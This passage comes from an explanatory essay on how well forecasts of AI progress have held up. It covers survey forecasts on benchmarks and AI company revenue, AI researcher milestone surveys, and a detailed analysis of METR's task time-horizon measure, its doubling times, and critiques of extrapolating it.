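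The respondents' written reasons suggest that extrapolation helped. According to Epoch AI, those whose forecasts for Cybench were too low often ignored past trends and argued that the tasks looked hard. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores in hacking. On RE-Bench, people who gave middling forecasts, which were the most accurate, tended to rely more on past rates of improvement.

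The median respondent also did well on two benchmarks that the statistical model did not cover. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks such as editing slides, the forecast was 60%, and the record rose from 24.5% to 72.6%. The tasks changed during the year, so the starting and final scores aren't strictly comparable. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the outcome was 40.7%.

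The FrontierMath result was partly luck, because the overall median fell between early forecasts that were too low and later ones that were too high. Before OpenAI announced o3, the record was 2%, and the median forecast was about 30 points too low. After o3 scored about 24% in OpenAI's own test, forecasts were about 10 points too high. In May 2025, an Epoch AI researcher wrote that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. As with MATH after Minerva, people who had just seen a large jump expected too much from the next year.

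Respondents could also give 80% intervals. The share of intervals that contained the outcome ranged from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified, and averaged 81% over the five benchmarks. On average, the intervals were almost perfectly calibrated, much better than those in the Hypermind contest. But every respondent forecast the same five outcomes, so the result is closer to five tests than to several hundred. People who expected very powerful AI by 2030 gave higher forecasts than the rest but were about as accurate.

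The forecasters did worse on the revenue of AI companies. Their median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They had again started from an outdated figure, $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure gives only about $19 billion. This is the reverse of the earlier Metaculus result, in which forecasters underestimated benchmarks but not the economic indicators.

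Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by forecasters who expected AI to automate its own development, made detailed predictions for the following years. The forecasters later compared these with events, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts actual progress at about 70 to 90% of the predicted speed.

### Milestones in surveys of AI researchers

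The best-known expert forecasts in AI give dates for milestones. In 2016 AI Impacts and its collaborators asked machine-learning researchers when 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, would become feasible. A task counted as feasible once a well-funded laboratory could do it within a year if it tried. For each task, the researchers gave the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible.

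Levermore (2023) checked the answers in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Because of the extra year in the definition, the test covered forecasts up to five and a half years ahead. By Levermore's count, 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, and the researchers' probabilities implied about 9. Multiplying or dividing the predicted time to every milestone by 1.5 would have made the forecasts less accurate.

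The researchers were much less successful at predicting which milestones would come first. Their Brier score was 0.21. This is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Giving each of the 32 tasks the same 28% chance, which implies about 9 successes, would have scored 0.22. This comparison is slightly unfair because Levermore rounded most of the researchers' probabilities down to the nearest one they had stated. The researchers did have some idea of the order, since AI had achieved four of the eight tasks to which they gave at least even odds by the deadline, compared with six of the other 24.

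AI progressed faster than experts expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at playing games and in robotics. They gave a 50% chance that AI would write good Python code by 2026, and it could do so by early 2023. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a person by about 2022, but none could by then.

The medians also look like rough guesses. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median date by which AI would have a 50% chance of success was exactly ten years away. The answers also changed with the wording. Researchers gave a median of ten years when asked when AI would have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song, but a median of 27.5% when asked for the chance that it could do so within ten years. Extrapolation from past data involves arbitrary choices too, such as which curve to fit, but its results don't depend on how a question is worded.

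Policy researcher Miles Brundage's record suggests that experts forecast better when they have data to extrapolate. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reported a Brier score of 0.22, only slightly better than always answering 50%. The forecasts were most accurate where quantitative extrapolation was possible, and worse where they relied on conversations with a few optimistic experts. Brundage had earlier extrapolated AI systems' median score on Atari games with some success. Most of the milestones in the 2016 survey had no comparable series of data.

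AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. It is too early to score most of the forecast dates. In 2022, the combined forecast gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060. In 2023, that date was 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. This 13-year shift means that the researchers had seen much more progress than they expected, that different people had answered, or that the earlier date had not been a very firm opinion.

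The 2016 respondents were furthest off in mathematics. They gave AI even odds of winning the Putnam competition for undergraduates by 2051, and of thinking up and proving theorems good enough for top journals by 2066. People were still underestimating AI in this field ten years later. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews a January 2026 prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, AI had proved dozens of new theorems, and the forecaster judged that the prediction had failed, though closer inspection made the failure less clear-cut.

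## The length of tasks AI agents can complete

METR's time horizon measures AI agents by how long the tasks they can complete, usually with a 50% chance of success, would take humans. It can compare weak and strong agents on one scale because task length has no upper limit, unlike a benchmark score, which stops at 100%. Horizons rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to roughly half a day for the best model of February 2026. Many forecasts of AI's future extend this trend.

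### From human times to a horizon

The suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from about a second to 30 hours, and a program grades each attempt. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

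Each agent then tries each task several times. METR fits an S-curve to the results, in which

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, meaning the task length at which it has a one-half chance of success, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/β).

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.8, and the curve then gives GPT-5 roughly a one in four chance on an eight-hour task.

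A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can consistently succeed at some two-hour tasks and consistently fail at others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These task lengths are based on how long the work takes people who are new to it, like a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would usually be faster.

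### Three doubling times

In March 2025, METR researchers reported that the length of the longest tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The published version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), adds that growth may have sped up since 2024. At the time, the data for 2024 onward suggested a doubling every three to five months, but that estimate was based on only six models.

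METR (2026) revised the estimates in January, after adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53. With the new tasks, the doubling time was 196 days (6.4 months) since 2019 and 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days (5.4 months), so much of the apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks. The changes lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

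These differences in doubling time change the forecast substantially within a year. The best model of November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 4.8 hours on the original tasks. A year later, the horizon would be 16 hours if it doubled every seven months, 33 hours if every 4.3 months, and 48 hours if every 3.6 months.

The next table tests the March 2025 trend on later models, using two forecasts that start from the 56-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. One forecast uses the seven-month doubling time, and the other uses four months, the middle of the range for 2024 onward. All figures in the table are in hours.

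| Model | Released | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.9 | 6.7 | About 12 |

After only a year, the long-run trend was two doublings too low for Opus 4.6, and the no-change forecast was 3.7 doublings too low. The faster rate was much more accurate, although a cautious forecaster in March 2025 had good reason to distrust a slope based on six models. Including older data made the forecast worse here, whereas a longer record gave better forecasts in most of the cost data that Farmer and Lafond studied.

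### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Some people who followed the trend closely had expected even faster growth in 2025. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant eight-hour horizons by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

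Ajeya Cotra, who had made the biological anchors forecast, erred in the other direction a few months later. In January 2026, she raised the long-run trend's forecast for the end of the year from just under 20 hours to a median of 24.

The right size for that adjustment depended on the trend line's starting year. Extending the original data from Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026 gives 20 hours at the average rate since 2019, 26 hours at the rate since 2023, and 62 hours at the rate since 2024. Cotra's median was close to 26 hours.

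Then METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.6 doublings, which would take more than a year even at the fastest of METR's three rates. Its lower end is the same as the revised estimate for Opus 4.5. Cotra put more weight on the individual results. Of 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. In March, Cotra wrote at Planned Obsolescence that the January forecast was much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours.

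If horizons double every 3.6 months from Opus 4.5 onward, they will reach about 61 hours at the end of 2026. The January median would then be 1.3 doublings too low, and the outcome would exceed Cotra's 80th percentile of 40 hours. The March guess would be too high, as were forecasts made just after large jumps on MATH and FrontierMath. A direct measurement could differ from this projection by a factor of two or more.

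### A faster-than-exponential forecast

The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 used a curve steeper than an exponential, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, and infinitely many of them take only 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months in total. The total is 27 months if each takes 15% less time, and 80 months if each takes 5% less. The forecast date therefore depends heavily on this percentage, which is very hard to estimate from a few years of noisy data.

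One main argument for such a curve is that AI will speed up its own development. The other is that very long tasks may not need much more skill than long ones, because people can divide them up. Cotra pointed out that a month of software work is fairly easy to split up, while an hour of debugging is not. An agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then manage projects of any size by giving pieces to copies of itself. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

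The curve was too steep at first. A commenter on tdo's post read it as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes that August, and Opus 4.6, two months after that date, reached a little over an hour, so the forecast was nearly two doublings too high. The scenario's authors graded it less harshly as a whole, putting progress at 70 to 90% of the predicted speed.

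By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues thought that the most important part of the *AI 2027* scenario was ahead of schedule (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They based this on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. They inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their full model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

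The table compares several simple extrapolations with the full model, giving the date by which each forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

| What the forecast extends | Date |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
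| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up in software research per point on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Productivity gains that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The range of about 16 months is narrow for such different methods, but several of them rely on evidence from one company over a short period. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check it. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

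Cotra (2026) used a small mechanistic model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to estimate what it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If only the methods speed up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work done, so researchers must do four to nine times as much. The easiest ideas also run out sooner at that pace, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a gain of about twelvefold.

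The agreement is encouraging, but self-reports are weak evidence, and each step of the calculation has a wide range. If the speed-up is real and compounds, it is an upward structural break in the trend, and every doubling time METR has fitted so far will be too long.

### Few long tasks

Long extrapolations depend most on the strongest models, and METR's older task suite measured those models least well. Only 31 of its tasks were estimated to take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

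In a March analysis, METR (2026) tested how much its results depended on its own choices. Leaving out publicly available tasks reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on these problems, and METR suspected that the difference simply showed how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

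The shape of the fitted curve can also give a model a lower score for better results. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon would have been 9 hours instead of 12. Failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve, so it has a similar flaw. In a January note, METR (2026) explained that getting better at very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon.

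Errors in the figures for how long tasks take humans add to the uncertainty. METR found that expert estimates are usually within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks ranked as longest are probably there partly because someone overestimated their length, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One rough correction lowered those models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

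Most of these problems affect the level of the trend more than its slope. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at recent rates it would move a forecast date by only four or five months.

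ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger engineers worked on the harder tasks. If they did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an average engineer. The estimated horizons of the best models would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than estimated.

Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with the scale. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data, and their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may also help to explain why METR's estimates for GPT-4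 fell so much in the January revision, since a small change in the results can change the estimated horizon a lot where task length barely affects success.

Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential trend. They plotted each model's ability without converting it into human time, and the rescaled plot matched METR's chart almost exactly. This suggests that the chart's straight line reflects a steady rise in ability, much like the one Ho and colleagues found across many benchmarks. The conversion into hours is less secure, because tasks of 50 or 500 hours may not continue the pattern of shorter ones. Their difficulty could rise steeply with length or hardly at all.

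Even with a perfect scale, forecasters would still have to choose which curve to fit. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable curves to the data. They fitted equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Horizons on ordinary work

METR's older tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check, but ordinary work often has neither. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests checked it. The November 2026 update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models judged philosophical arguments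 less well than people did.

People disagree about whether the trend holds outside such tidy tasks. METR reports similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons differ greatly between them. Nathan Witkin, who wrote an essay against the METR graph, objected in a discussion at Transformer that many of the other benchmarks also rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and that AI companies tune their models for all of them. If so, similar growth across these benchmarks adds little independent evidence for the trend.

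Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the projections with data that OpenAI and Google had released about work inside their companies. Naam converted models' scores on Epoch AI's index of ability into METR-style horizons at 80% success. For the models the companies were using, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models on September 1, 2026, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

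Naam addresses the objection that Epoch AI's index may be the wrong basis for the comparison. The converted figure of 26.7 hours is close to the length of the longest task in METR's older suite, so that suite could not reliably confirm it. Naam also addresses the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, but could not check this because Anthropic has not published comparable data.

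The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible, for example because the agent lacks access to something it needs. Even a small share of these would greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of tasks of every length are impossible. To succeed at 80% overall, an agent must then complete 94% of the others, which raises the required odds of success on those tasks from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, so going from even odds to 4 to 1 shortens the horizon about tenfold. On the same curve, going from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1 shortens it about tenfold again. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length, however capable it was.

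The human times may differ too. METR bases its times on people with little background knowledge of a task. If OpenAI and Google used the time their own experienced staff would need, they would list shorter times for the same work. Together, these two effects could explain much of a 33-fold gap even if the models were equally capable.

A constant gap would also matter less than a factor of 33 suggests, because 33 is about five doublings. At 3.6 months each, internal work would lag METR's tasks by about a year and a half. Naam's evidence on growth is a bigger problem for the forecasts, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. If that continues, the gap will keep widening, and METR's doubling time will not apply to ordinary research work. But four months is barely one doubling at METR's rate, and a single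 new model could reverse the result.
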